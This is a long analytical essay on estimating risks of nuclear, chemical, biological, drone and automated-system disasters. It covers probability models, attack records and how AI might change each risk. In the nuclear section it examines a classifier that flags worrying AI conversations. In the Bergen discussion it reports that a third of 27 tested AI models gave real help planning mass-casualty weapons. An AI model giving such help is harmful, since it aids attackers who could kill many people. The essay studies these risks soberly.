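Mueller's calculation is also very sensitive to differences between groups. If 99% of groups have a one-in-three chance of passing each barrier and 1% are capable enough to have a 90% chance, the average chance at the first barrier is 34%. Multiplying that average across twenty barriers gives one in 2.5 billion, but the actual chance of passing all twenty is about one in 800, because almost every group that gets past the early barriers is one of the capable few. Each probability has to be the chance for a group that has already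 passed the earlier barriers, which is probably higher than the chance for a group chosen at random. Bunn's three broad steps can err in the opposite direction, because someone who puts a single number on a long and difficult stage can easily forget several of the ways it could fail.

No nuclear terrorist attack has occurred in the twenty years since Bunn's article. That outcome had about a 50% chance under his numbers and was practically certain under Mueller's, so it favours Mueller by only two to one, which isn't enough to settle the matter. It does count heavily against the highest estimates, since a yearly chance of one in two would make twenty years without an attack a one-in-a-million event. Downes and Hobbs describe published yearly probabilities as ranging from one in three billion to more than one in two. But the high figure comes from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist,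 and Bunn treats Allison's estimate as one for a whole decade.

In *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, Allison replies to Mueller that it hardly matters whether the chance is 1% or 20%, because the consequences call for much the same response. With Bunn's cost figure, even a 1% chance in a decade means an expected loss of $40 billion, which would justify substantial security spending. But the argument fails if Mueller's numbers are right, because they imply an expected loss of $7,000, less than the cost of one guard. Defending large security budgets therefore requires showing that Mueller's estimate is far too low, and the best reason to think so is that the barriers are not independent of one another.

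### What such models are good for

Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", a risk with too little evidence for any probability to be meaningful. For example, Bunn's estimate for one way of acquiring material rests on two groups, both of which failed. Downes and Hobbs also object that the models take the attackers' choices as inputs, when those choices are what an analyst most wants to predict. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination. A fixed chain of probabilities can't represent such reactions. Downes and Hobbs would still use models to find out where experts disagree.

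The National Academies' committee reached a similar view. It found little direct evidence about nuclear terrorism and said that analysts often have only expert opinion to go on. It doubted that an overall risk figure would help policymakers much, but was more hopeful about narrower questions, such as which nuclear sites to inspect and how often, or how much each of two investments would reduce the risk.

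Bunn uses his model to estimate the effect of a counter-terrorism policy that removes 20% of the terrorist groups in the model and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%. He reports that the risk of nuclear terrorism over a decade falls from 29% to 9.4%, but he mistakenly uses the yearly probability of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% probability for each attempt. The correct result is 15%. The policy roughly halves the risk (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48), and it would do the same in Mueller's model. An analyst can therefore compare two policies that cost about the same without knowing the absolute risk. Deciding whether either policy is worth its cost requires an estimate of the absolute risk, which is disputed.

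### What AI might still affect

The two models also differ in how much AI could raise the risk. In Bunn's, if AI raised the chance of success at the technical step from 40% to 100%, the largest possible improvement, the risk over a decade would rise from 29% to 60%. Halving the chance of obtaining the material would bring it back down to 35%. In Mueller's, slight help at each of the twenty barriers, raising the chance of passing it from one in three to one in two, multiplies the risk by more than 3,000. If advice helps with only ten barriers because the other ten are physical, the risk rises by a factor of 58, to just one in 60 million per attempt. These are exercises with disputed inputs, but in both models AI matters much less if the barriers to obtaining the material hold.

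AI could weaken those barriers indirectly, since it may make it easier for outsiders to deceive or pressure employees with authorized access. Sites can use the same technology to notice unusual behaviour and discrepancies in their records, and border agencies can use it to sort real alarms from false ones. There is too little public evidence to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. AI could also change how often groups try. Bunn expects a group to make more attempts when it thinks success is likely, so a chatbot that gave false confidence could increase the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed.

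AI companies can also watch for people who ask their systems for help. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a program called a classifier that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The agency's staff had spent a year testing Anthropic's Claude models and then supplied a list of warning signs. In tests on artificial conversations, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall.

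These three percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used just over 300 prompts, so only about 80 can have been harmless. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4% even though there were no false alarms in those 80 cases.

Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter in real use, where worrying conversations are rare. Suppose that ten in every million conversations about nuclear subjects are worrying and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations and nine or ten worrying ones, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. After Anthropic began using the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it found false alarms when events in the Middle East led many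 people to ask about nuclear weapons. A second system, which summarizes flagged conversations in groups, identified these as discussions of the news.

The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic staff who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because nobody wrote those questions to test the classifier. Neither result measures how much a missed conversation would have helped anyone. The classifier covers only Anthropic's service, although the company said it would share its approach with other developers. It can't monitor a model that people download and run on their own computers, whereas guards and inventories protect nuclear and radioactive materials whichever model an attacker uses.

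## Chemical and biological attacks by non-state groups

Models of nuclear terrorism have no attacks to check against, but analysts can count chemical and biological attacks, which make up a tiny part of terrorism. Tin, Margus and Ciottone (2021), in *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks*, sorted the attacks in the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) from 1970 to 2019 by weapon. Attackers used explosives or firearms in about three-quarters of them, and these weapons caused 67% of the 339,435 deaths. Only 0.2% of attacks, or roughly 340, involved unconventional weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

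### The record since 1990

START keeps a separate database of events in which a non-state group or individual, usually with an ideological motive, used unconventional weapons or plotted to. It holds 593 events from 1990 to mid-2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks (Binder 2025, in *Foundational Datasets*). The weapons' unconventional effects killed at least 546 people and injured at least 5,845. That is about 16 deaths a year worldwide, compared with nearly 7,000 a year from terrorism of all kinds in the GTD.

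The true toll is probably higher, because 28 of the attacks have no reliable death count. The total also depends on whether it includes people killed by explosives in the same attacks. An earlier edition of the database, which listed 980 deaths up to 2020, probably did include them. In 2006 and 2007, for example, al-Qaeda in Iraq set off a series of bombs containing chlorine. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, said that the deaths came from the blasts rather than the chlorine. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen quotes him in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy.

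These attacks caused 546 known deaths in total, so it is very unlikely that any one of them killed 1,000 people. By the rule of three, 35 years without an attack that deadly are compatible with any rate up to about 9% a year, and 284 attacks without one are compatible with a chance of up to 1% per attack. The per-attack limit applies only to the kind of people in the database. Binder finds that they generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills, so their failures are weak evidence of what a team of experienced scientists could do.

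Unlike the GTD, this database includes plots that never reached an attack. Of the known plots, 309 were abandoned by the plotters or stopped by the authorities, and the other 48% led to an attack or an attempt. The share for all plots is probably lower, because a plot that its members quietly drop seldom leaves a record. START knows of 32 abandoned plots, and in at least 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack.

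The attacks came in bursts. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo carried out the first in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq the second in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, the third from 2014 to 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks happened during an insurgency, and every attack since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. Few years had close to the average of eight attacks, so the constant-rate formula fits this record badly. It would be better to estimate how often persistent groups appear and how many attacks each one makes.

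Events have become less frequent since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. The data end in June 2024, nineteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they can't show whether later AI systems have reversed the trend.

These figures mostly leave out purely criminal poisonings. START's list of individual perpetrators, which goes back to 1932, includes twelve criminals who each killed at least five people and together killed 203. A study of terrorism can reasonably exclude them, but an estimate of AI's effect on deliberate poisoning should include them, because an AI system could help a murderer with no ideological motive as easily as a terrorist.

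### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a religious group led by Shoko Asahara, who preached that the world was about to end. It had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, according to Bergen, and it recruited some of Japan's best science graduates. Its case is the closest thing on record to a test of what a rich and determined group can achieve with chemical and biological weapons.

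Aum Shinrikyo began working on biological weapons in about 1990. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek calls this the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered, and notes that the group continued despite repeated failures. The programme killed nobody. Aum later turned to chemical weapons too, and in June 1994 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a land dispute involving the group. Eight people died, one of them years later. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The death toll is usually given as 13, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020.

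Counts of the injured are less certain. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, an emergency medicine paper, lists 5,500 injured in Tokyo, 500 in Matsumoto and 1,500 in a 2016 attack in Iraq. These add up to 7,500, more than START's total for all 284 attacks. The most likely explanation is that some sources count everyone who went to hospital, including many people who were frightened but barely exposed.

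*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) uses key insiders' accounts to study the difficulties the group faced. A lack of practical skill seems to have been the main limit, because a science degree does not give anyone experience of making weapons. Money and formal education were not obstacles.

For years the police did little to hinder Aum either. They were reluctant to investigate a registered religious body, and after the Matsumoto attack they suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. That changed in January 1995, when a newspaper reported traces of sarin near one of Aum's compounds and the group destroyed much of what it had made. The Tokyo District Court, which sentenced Asahara to death in 2004, found that he had ordered the subway attack to disrupt police raids he expected. Two days after the attack, the police raided the group's premises and ended the programme.

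Thirteen deaths were far fewer than Aum wanted, but a persistent group can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of killing hundreds of people and the group learns nothing from its failures, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Arresting the members after the first attempt would prevent the other nineteen, so detection is valuable even when it comes too late to stop the first.

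### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Many officials became convinced that foreign terrorists had biological weapons, because the letters came just after the 11 September attacks and included the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great".

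The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the anthrax and acted alone. The Justice Department's 2010 case summary relied on genetic tests linking the anthrax to a flask in his care, the unusual hours he had spent alone in the laboratory, and signs of serious mental illness. It suggested that he acted because he feared for the future of the vaccine programme he had worked on for much of his career.

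No court tested this evidence, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The FBI had spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government paid him a $5.8 million settlement. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, and that the link to the flask was weaker than the Justice Department had stated. Other people also had access to the flask. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the genetic testing, partly because the FBI had not measured how uncertain the results were.

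None of these reviews found that the FBI had accused the wrong man. A panel of mostly psychiatric experts, authorized by a federal judge to study Ivins's medical records, thought the records supported the case against him. That case is plausible but unproven. Even if Ivins was innocent, the sender was probably someone with training and access to a laboratory, which matters more for estimating risk than the sender's name. Binder reports that sophisticated biological plots are extremely uncommon and limited to criminal cases involving insiders.

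The two cases produced low tolls for different reasons:

| Possible limit | Aum Shinrikyo | The anthrax letters, if the FBI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | wanted mass deaths | may have wanted alarm more than deaths |
| Skill | probably the main limit | came with the job |
| Organisation | large and loyal | one person needed none |
| Material | not the main limit | came with the job |
| Detection | late, but ended the programme | failed until after the attacks |

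The entry for intent in the last column is an inference. Some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. AI would have added little to what an anthrax researcher already knew. It could have helped Aum more, because Aum had money and willing people but lacked experience.

### Two readings of a low base rate

Very deadly chemical and biological attacks may be rare because the task is hard, so that people try and fail. They may also be rare because few capable people have wanted to carry one out. The record of completed attacks can look the same in both cases, but AI's effect would differ greatly. In this invented example, AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by ten, up to a maximum of 100%:

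| | The task is hard | Few capable people want to |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 0.01 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.5% | 50% |
| Completed attacks per year without AI | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Chance of success with AI | 5% | 100% |
| Completed attacks per year with AI | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Chance of an attack in ten years, without AI | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of an attack in ten years, with AI | 39% | 10% |

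AI can at most double the risk in this example if capable people would usually succeed without it, unless it also makes more people willing and able to try. The risk can rise much further if attempts are common and usually fail.

There is evidence for both readings. Al-Qaeda certainly wanted chemical weapons. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2026) describes how American forces in Afghanistan found written plans for them, laboratories and videotapes of experiments. The group then lost its bases in the invasion, so we can't tell from this episode whether it would have succeeded with more time. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It made chemical weapons, but Bergen judges that they were crude and that the group never had an effective programme.

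Suppose we count Aum and the Islamic State as two well-resourced groups that each tried and failed to kill at least 1,000 people in one attack. The probability of two failures is 25% if each group had a 50% chance of success, 81% if it had a 10% chance, and 98% if it had a 1% chance. The record therefore favours a 1% chance over a 50% chance by about four to one, but we can hardly use it to distinguish 1% from 10%. The Islamic State is also a doubtful test because it used chemicals mostly on the battlefield. Binder complains that researchers have long confused insurgents of this kind with terrorists.

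Bergen and his colleague Swati Pandey studied 79 people responsible for five major jihadist attacks and found that more than half had been to university, where engineering was the most popular subject. Yet the attackers chose bombs and hijacked aircraft. This fits the second reading, but also the first, since people who understand how hard an attack would be have good reason to choose an easier one.

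The two readings are partly connected because difficulty affects what people attempt. The 12 groups that dropped an unconventional plot for a conventional one may have done so because they got stuck. If AI had helped them past that point, it would have raised both the number of serious attempts and the chance that each succeeded. In the first column of the table, tripling the number of attempts as well would bring the rate to 0.15 attacks a year, or a 78% chance of at least one attack in ten years.

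How much AI helps a group also depends on why the task is hard for that group. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, AI tools can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of trials that biological weapons require. This would help a group like Aum a lot, but it would be less useful to a group that can't obtain the material or that the police are already watching.

### Bergen against Arnold and Mauroni

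Bergen argues that the alarm about these weapons after 2001 was exaggerated. Fear that Iraq might give them to terrorists helped lead the United States to invade in 2003, but Iraq turned out to have none. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians. Since 2001, terrorists have used chemical weapons repeatedly but killed few people with them.

He nevertheless thinks AI and synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms, may now lower the barriers that made earlier groups fail. In August 2026, Stanford scientists announced that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, none of which causes disease in people. He also cites the organization Tech Against Terrorism, which tested 27 AI models and judged that a third of them gave real help with planning or making unconventional weapons for a mass-casualty attack. Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group,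 has already used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, according to interviews with 27 former members.

The best reply to Bergen is that his evidence covers only some of the steps needed for an attack. Designing a harmless virus in a leading laboratory is very different from a terrorist group making a dangerous one, and he accepts that the work is highly complex and needs special facilities. A useful answer from a chatbot doesn't show what a person can then do with it, so researchers run uplift trials to measure that. Boko Haram's members used AI for weapons that they already favoured. Bergen finds the new warnings more credible than the old ones because they come from AI industry leaders instead of politicians, but those leaders have a commercial interest in making their products seem powerful. Their warnings also invite regulation, so self-interest doesn't fully explain them, but they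 are still weaker evidence than a test.

In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) object to basing policy on what is merely possible. Arnold has worked on arms control for the US government, and Mauroni is an analyst with 40 years' experience of chemical and biological defence. They accept that concerns about AI may be valid, but argue that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons are drawing attention away from existing threats, such as Russia's use of chemical agents in Ukraine. The US government has also been cutting the staff, reports and meetings that used to bring technical experts into policymaking. Arnold and Mauroni want officials to test the assumptions behind each scenario and give more weight to data on actual events.

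The best objection to relying on past events is that they happened before capable AI, so they can't show what capable AI will do. If AI removes an important barrier, the first clear evidence might be a successful attack. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates the capability for such an attack. This argument is most persuasive for measures that would be useful anyway, such as faster detection of outbreaks, which also helps against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents. It is less persuasive for costly measures that would help only against AI-assisted attacks.

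Whether those measures are worth their cost depends on the probability of an attack, which neither article gives. A scenario can be a reason to estimate that probability, but it can't replace the estimate. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people. If that chance is 1% a year, the safeguard saves 50 lives a year on average, at $2 million each. If it is 0.1%, the safeguard saves five, at $20 million each. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the safeguard would be worth buying in the first case but not the second.

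Better data would help both sides. Arnold and Mauroni report that the US government stopped funding START's database of unconventional weapons in 2024. According to them, the team still collects data but can no longer afford to maintain the database, and they suggest that private companies concerned about these risks should help pay for it. Data on failed and abandoned plots would be especially useful, because such plots are more common than deadly attacks and court files sometimes show where the plotters got stuck. If AI is reducing the skill an attack requires, more plotters should be getting past the stages at which earlier ones gave up.

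## Drones and other small devices

Unconventional weapons are worrying because one of them might kill a great many people. Small devices raise a different possibility, which is that thousands of cheap drones, each able to kill only a few people, could together kill as many as one large weapon. The expected toll is

deaths = number of devices used × average deaths per device

The average number of casualties per device includes devices that fail, miss or are stopped by defences. A low average can still add up to a large total, but only if the attacker can field enough devices. Nearly all the evidence on both the average and the number of devices an attacker can field comes from wars.

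### Civilian deaths in Ukraine

Short-range drones, which soldiers fly near the front line, killed 226 civilians in Ukraine in 2024 and 577 in 2025, according to *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026). The toll kept rising in the first half of 2026. *‘Hunted’ by drones* (UN News, 2026) gives the figures for June, *Ukraine* (Global Issues, 2026) gives those for July, and *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026) gives those for October.

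| | Killed | Injured | Killed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 19 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 48 |
| June 2026 | 89 | 588 | 89 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 111 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 68 |

There were about six or seven injuries for every death throughout, so the toll probably rose because drones hit more people, not because each hit became deadlier. The 2025 total was an average of 1.6 deaths a day. Deaths spread out like this are a terrible harm, but they are not a mass-casualty event. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026) reports that one bombing on 2 November 2026 killed 72 people, by the Ukrainian authorities' count. Short-range drones killed 68 civilians in all of October.

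These figures cover only civilians whose deaths the UN could verify. Drones have killed far more soldiers, and Ukrainian officials attribute most Russian battlefield casualties to them. Small drones can therefore kill very large numbers of people in total, but Russia and Ukraine each make millions of them and rely on factories, foreign suppliers, training schools and military budgets.

On 2 July 2026 Russia launched 74 missiles and almost 500 long-range drones, mainly at Kyiv, and the UN counted at least 30 civilians killed. That is about one death for every 19 weapons. At the same ratio, killing 1,000 people would take about 19,000 weapons. The ratio would differ elsewhere, because Kyiv has air defences and shelters and not every weapon was meant to kill people.

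### Sudan and the role of foreign suppliers

Drones account for a much larger share of civilian deaths in Sudan, where the army is fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). The UN confirmed over 2,230 civilian deaths from January to October 2026 and attributed over 1,630 of them (73%) to drones, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026).

The RSF is not a state, but it has had outside help in getting its drones. The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026) cites findings by ACLED, an organisation that collects data on armed conflict, that the RSF gets them through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. Its attacks therefore don't prove that a non-state group could kill on this scale without such help. The army's drones come from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt. ACLED also found that drone attacks in Sudan rose by 81% in 2025 while deaths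 from them rose by 600%, so deaths per attack nearly quadrupled (7 ÷ 1.81 = 3.9). An analyst can't treat deaths per device as a constant, particularly when foreign states are supplying new equipment.

Some single drone attacks in Sudan have killed more than 50 people. In September 2025, an RSF drone killed more than 70 people at a mosque in El Fasher. The toll of an attack in the disputed region of Abyei on 19 October 2026 is still uncertain. ABC News' *Drone strike on a market in disputed African region of Abyei* (2026) cites an official who said it killed at least 153 people. Ynet's *At least 226 reported killed in Sudan drone strike on crowded market* (2026) gives a higher figure and reports that Sudan's army acknowledged a strike. According to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), the UN's peacekeeping chief said in November that at least 30 people had died and that peacekeepers were still checking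 whether the toll was higher.

### Attacks by other armed groups

Many groups without an army's resources also use drones. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state groups that used them in at least one attack in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. This measures how widely drones have spread but not how much each group uses them, so a gang that used one drone once counts the same as Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF).

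Counts of attacks are more informative, though they can disagree a great deal. For Colombia, The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) reports two series:

| Drone attacks in Colombia | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 |
| Ministry of defence | 0 | 61 | 333 |

Both show a steep rise, but the ministry's total for 2025 is more than double ACLED's. In Africa, analysts recorded nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, accounts for more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026). Islamic State's West African branch had carried out only ten drone attacks since 2024 at the time of ACLED's count.

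Most of these attacks targeted soldiers, police or rival groups, and the counts don't include deaths. Worldwide deaths from terrorism fell in 2025, so the spread of drones has not yet led to an obvious jump in the total.

Drone campaigns that killed thousands of people have depended on a state's factories or on a state's willingness to supply a group. But a non-state group may already have used drones to cause a mass-casualty event, defined as one with at least 50 deaths. A drone attack on a military academy in Homs, Syria, in October 2023 killed at least 89 people according to the Syrian government, and more than 120 according to a monitoring group. The government blamed insurgents with foreign backing, but nobody claimed the attack.

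That record could also change quickly. *On the Horizon*, an article on drones and terrorism in the journal CTC Sentinel, describes how groups such as Islamic State adopted commercial drones in a short burst in the mid-2010s, after which their methods stabilized. A forecast that extends a steady trend would miss another burst like that.

### The exploding pagers and radios

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded across Lebanon and parts of Syria. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. Published tolls range from 37 to 42 dead, including children, and roughly 3,000 to 3,500 injured, many of whom lost eyes or fingers.

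Israel's intelligence services had tampered with the devices before Hezbollah bought them. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged in November 2024 that he had approved the operation. Former Israeli agents told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that work on the radios had begun about ten years earlier. The operation needed front companies, technical staff, years of secrecy and a customer willing to order thousands of devices.

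The attack killed fewer than 50 people over the two days. Hezbollah had bought about 5,000 of the pagers and a larger number of radios, so there was less than one death for every 100 devices. An analyst using a threshold of 50 deaths would leave the attack out, but one using a definition that also counts serious injuries, like California's, would include it. The Global Terrorism Database would leave it out either way, because a state carried out the attack.

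The attack shows that a large number of everyday objects can injure thousands of people almost at once. It is weak evidence that a terrorist group could do the same, because it depended on control of a supply chain. Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields on 1 June 2025 is also weak evidence of what a terrorist group could do. Ukraine said it used 117 drones, which it had smuggled into Russia months before, according to Daily Maverick (2025). President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation had taken more than 18 months to prepare and that each drone had its own operator.

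### The argument from autonomy

If every drone needs a pilot, an attack with 10,000 drones at once needs 10,000 trained people who can keep a secret. Drones that find and attack people without a pilot would remove this limit. The best-known statement of this argument is *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. In the film, tiny drones recognise and kill particular people, first in a company's demonstration and then in attacks on politicians and students, and nobody can identify the attackers. Russell warns at the end that the film shows the result of combining technologies that already exist. He has argued elsewhere that such weapons would be weapons of mass destruction, because the number of people they kill would depend on how many weapons someone could buy rather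 than how many soldiers they had.

The reasoning is correct about pilots, but it leaves supply as the next limit. The number of drones that someone can use at once is the smaller of two numbers, the drones they have and the drones their pilots can control. Two invented cases show how much autonomy could add:

| | Small group | Army |
|---|---|---|
| Drones in stock | 60 | 1,000,000 |
| Pilots | 20 | 10,000 |
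| Most drones at once, one pilot each | 20 | 10,000 |
| Most drones at once, no pilots needed | 60 | 1,000,000 |
| Increase | 3 times | 100 times |

Autonomy helps the army far more because the army has many more drones than pilots. It would also help a group that a state had supplied with many drones, which makes the state's decision about whether to supply them more important.

Paul Scharre, an expert on military technology, argued in *Why You Shouldn't Fear Slaughterbots* (2017) that the film rests on four doubtful assumptions: governments will mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, no defence will work, governments will fail to keep the drones from terrorists, and terrorists will be able to carry out large coordinated attacks. Russell and three colleagues published a reply in 2018 defending the film's warning.

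Events since then have weakened part of Scharre's case. Governments now mass-produce small armed drones, although for use against armies. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states are producing and exporting many more armed drones than before. More production gives terrorist groups more chances to buy, steal or receive them. Scharre's last point has held up better, since no terrorist group is known to have launched thousands of drones at once.

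Reliability is another reason for doubt. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts* notes that drones have not always been as cheap, low-risk and precise as buyers expected. Autonomous drones would also share software, so one fault could disable all of them (a common-cause failure). That would work against the attacker, but shared software also raises the chance that every drone works. Suppose 1,000 identical devices each have a 50% chance of working. If their failures are independent, almost certainly between 450 and 550 will work. If one shared fault decides the outcome, either all 1,000 work or none do. Both cases average 500 working devices, but the second has a 50% chance of an attack twice that size.

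The risk of being identified deters some attackers more than others. A government that attacked a city with thousands of drones would have to expect retaliation, because investigators could trace so large a supply. A terrorist group that wants credit for an attack has less reason to fear being identified. Investigators also don't always get a quick or agreed answer, as in Homs, where no one claimed responsibility for the attack.

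### Autonomy in use

Autonomous functions have reached the battlefield gradually. By 2025 both Russia and Ukraine had drones on which software did part of the flying, while a person usually still chose the target. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Ukrainian unit had used drone-coordination software more than 100 times. The unit typically used three drones with a crew of three, instead of the nine people the job would otherwise have needed. That saves labour, but it still requires one person per drone and is very far from the swarms in the film.

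An older, disputed case comes from Libya. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Libyan government had used drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone while operating without that link.

The evidence for non-state groups is thinner. Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* quotes an analyst, Lyammouri, who says that AI tools that run offline are speeding up the use of drones by armed groups in the Sahel. He says the groups also use such tools to write training material and press releases. If true, this would be uplift, but it is one analyst's claim, and help with training or propaganda is very different from a drone that selects its victims. There is no well-documented case of a non-state group killing people with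 drones that selected their victims.

### Controls

Controls on drones are most useful against attacks that use many of them, because larger attacks take more steps that the authorities could notice. Suppose that each order, delivery or new recruit has a 1% chance of drawing their attention, independently of the others. A plot with ten such steps then has about a 10% chance of being discovered (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and one with 300 steps has about a 95% chance. These controls can therefore make a very large attack much less likely even if they stop few small ones.

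Governments wrote export rules mainly with armies in mind. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987 and has 35 member countries, covers missiles and large drones, so most small commercial drones fall outside it. China makes most of the world's commercial drones, and since September 2024 it has banned the export of any civilian drone that the exporter knows is meant for war or terrorism. How well this ban works depends on what sellers know about their customers and how seriously officials enforce it.

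The United States and the European Union require many drone owners to register, and most registered drones in the United States must broadcast an identity signal in flight. These rules help the police find careless owners and tell ordinary flights from suspicious ones, but a determined attacker has no reason to register. After an attack, investigators can also trace parts from the wreckage to the companies that made and sold them, as the British organisation Conflict Armament Research does with weapons recovered in wars. This cannot prevent the first attack, but it can expose the supplier before many more follow.

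Governments are also spending more on detecting drones near airports and public events. In the United States, only a few federal agencies could legally disable a drone until Congress extended this power to trained state and local police in December 2025. But false alarms can close an airport, and disabling a drone over a crowd can injure people.

No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and international talks about them have moved slowly. Countries have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The members gave their group of experts until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three against. The United States also opposed a similar resolution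 in a committee vote in November 2025.

The law on exploding pagers is more developed than the law on autonomous weapons. A protocol to the same convention, which Israel has joined, already bans booby-traps made to look like harmless portable objects. UN human rights experts said that the 2024 pager attack violated international law, while Israel's defenders describe it as a precise strike on an enemy's fighters. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face similar disputes, and terrorist groups would not sign it. It could still reduce the risk from terrorist groups if it led governments to make fewer autonomous weapons, guard them better and stop giving them to armed groups.

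## Automated industrial processes and attacks on their controls

Software controls aircraft, chemical plants, dams and power stations. It can contribute to a disaster when it fails on its own or when somebody attacks it. Analysts have to estimate these two risks separately because only attackers adapt to defences. The best-documented recent failures of automatic control come from aviation, where investigators have compared what the designers assumed with what the crews did.

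### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, a model that had entered service in May 2017. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, so an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

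Boeing had added MCAS because the new model's larger engines changed how the plane handled. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on only one, so the pilots were the main barrier against a false reading. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed.

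The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines why Boeing expected pilots to cope with an unintended activation of MCAS. Boeing had classed such an activation as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It had tested pilots in a flight simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the sensor failure behind the movement. When the sensor failed in flight, it also made the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings, so the crews faced a much more confusing problem than the pilots in the simulator.

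This was a common-cause failure, because one bad sensor triggered the dangerous movement and also made it harder for the pilots to recognise. An alert meant to warn the pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not report this test result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft, and the rules did not require it to.

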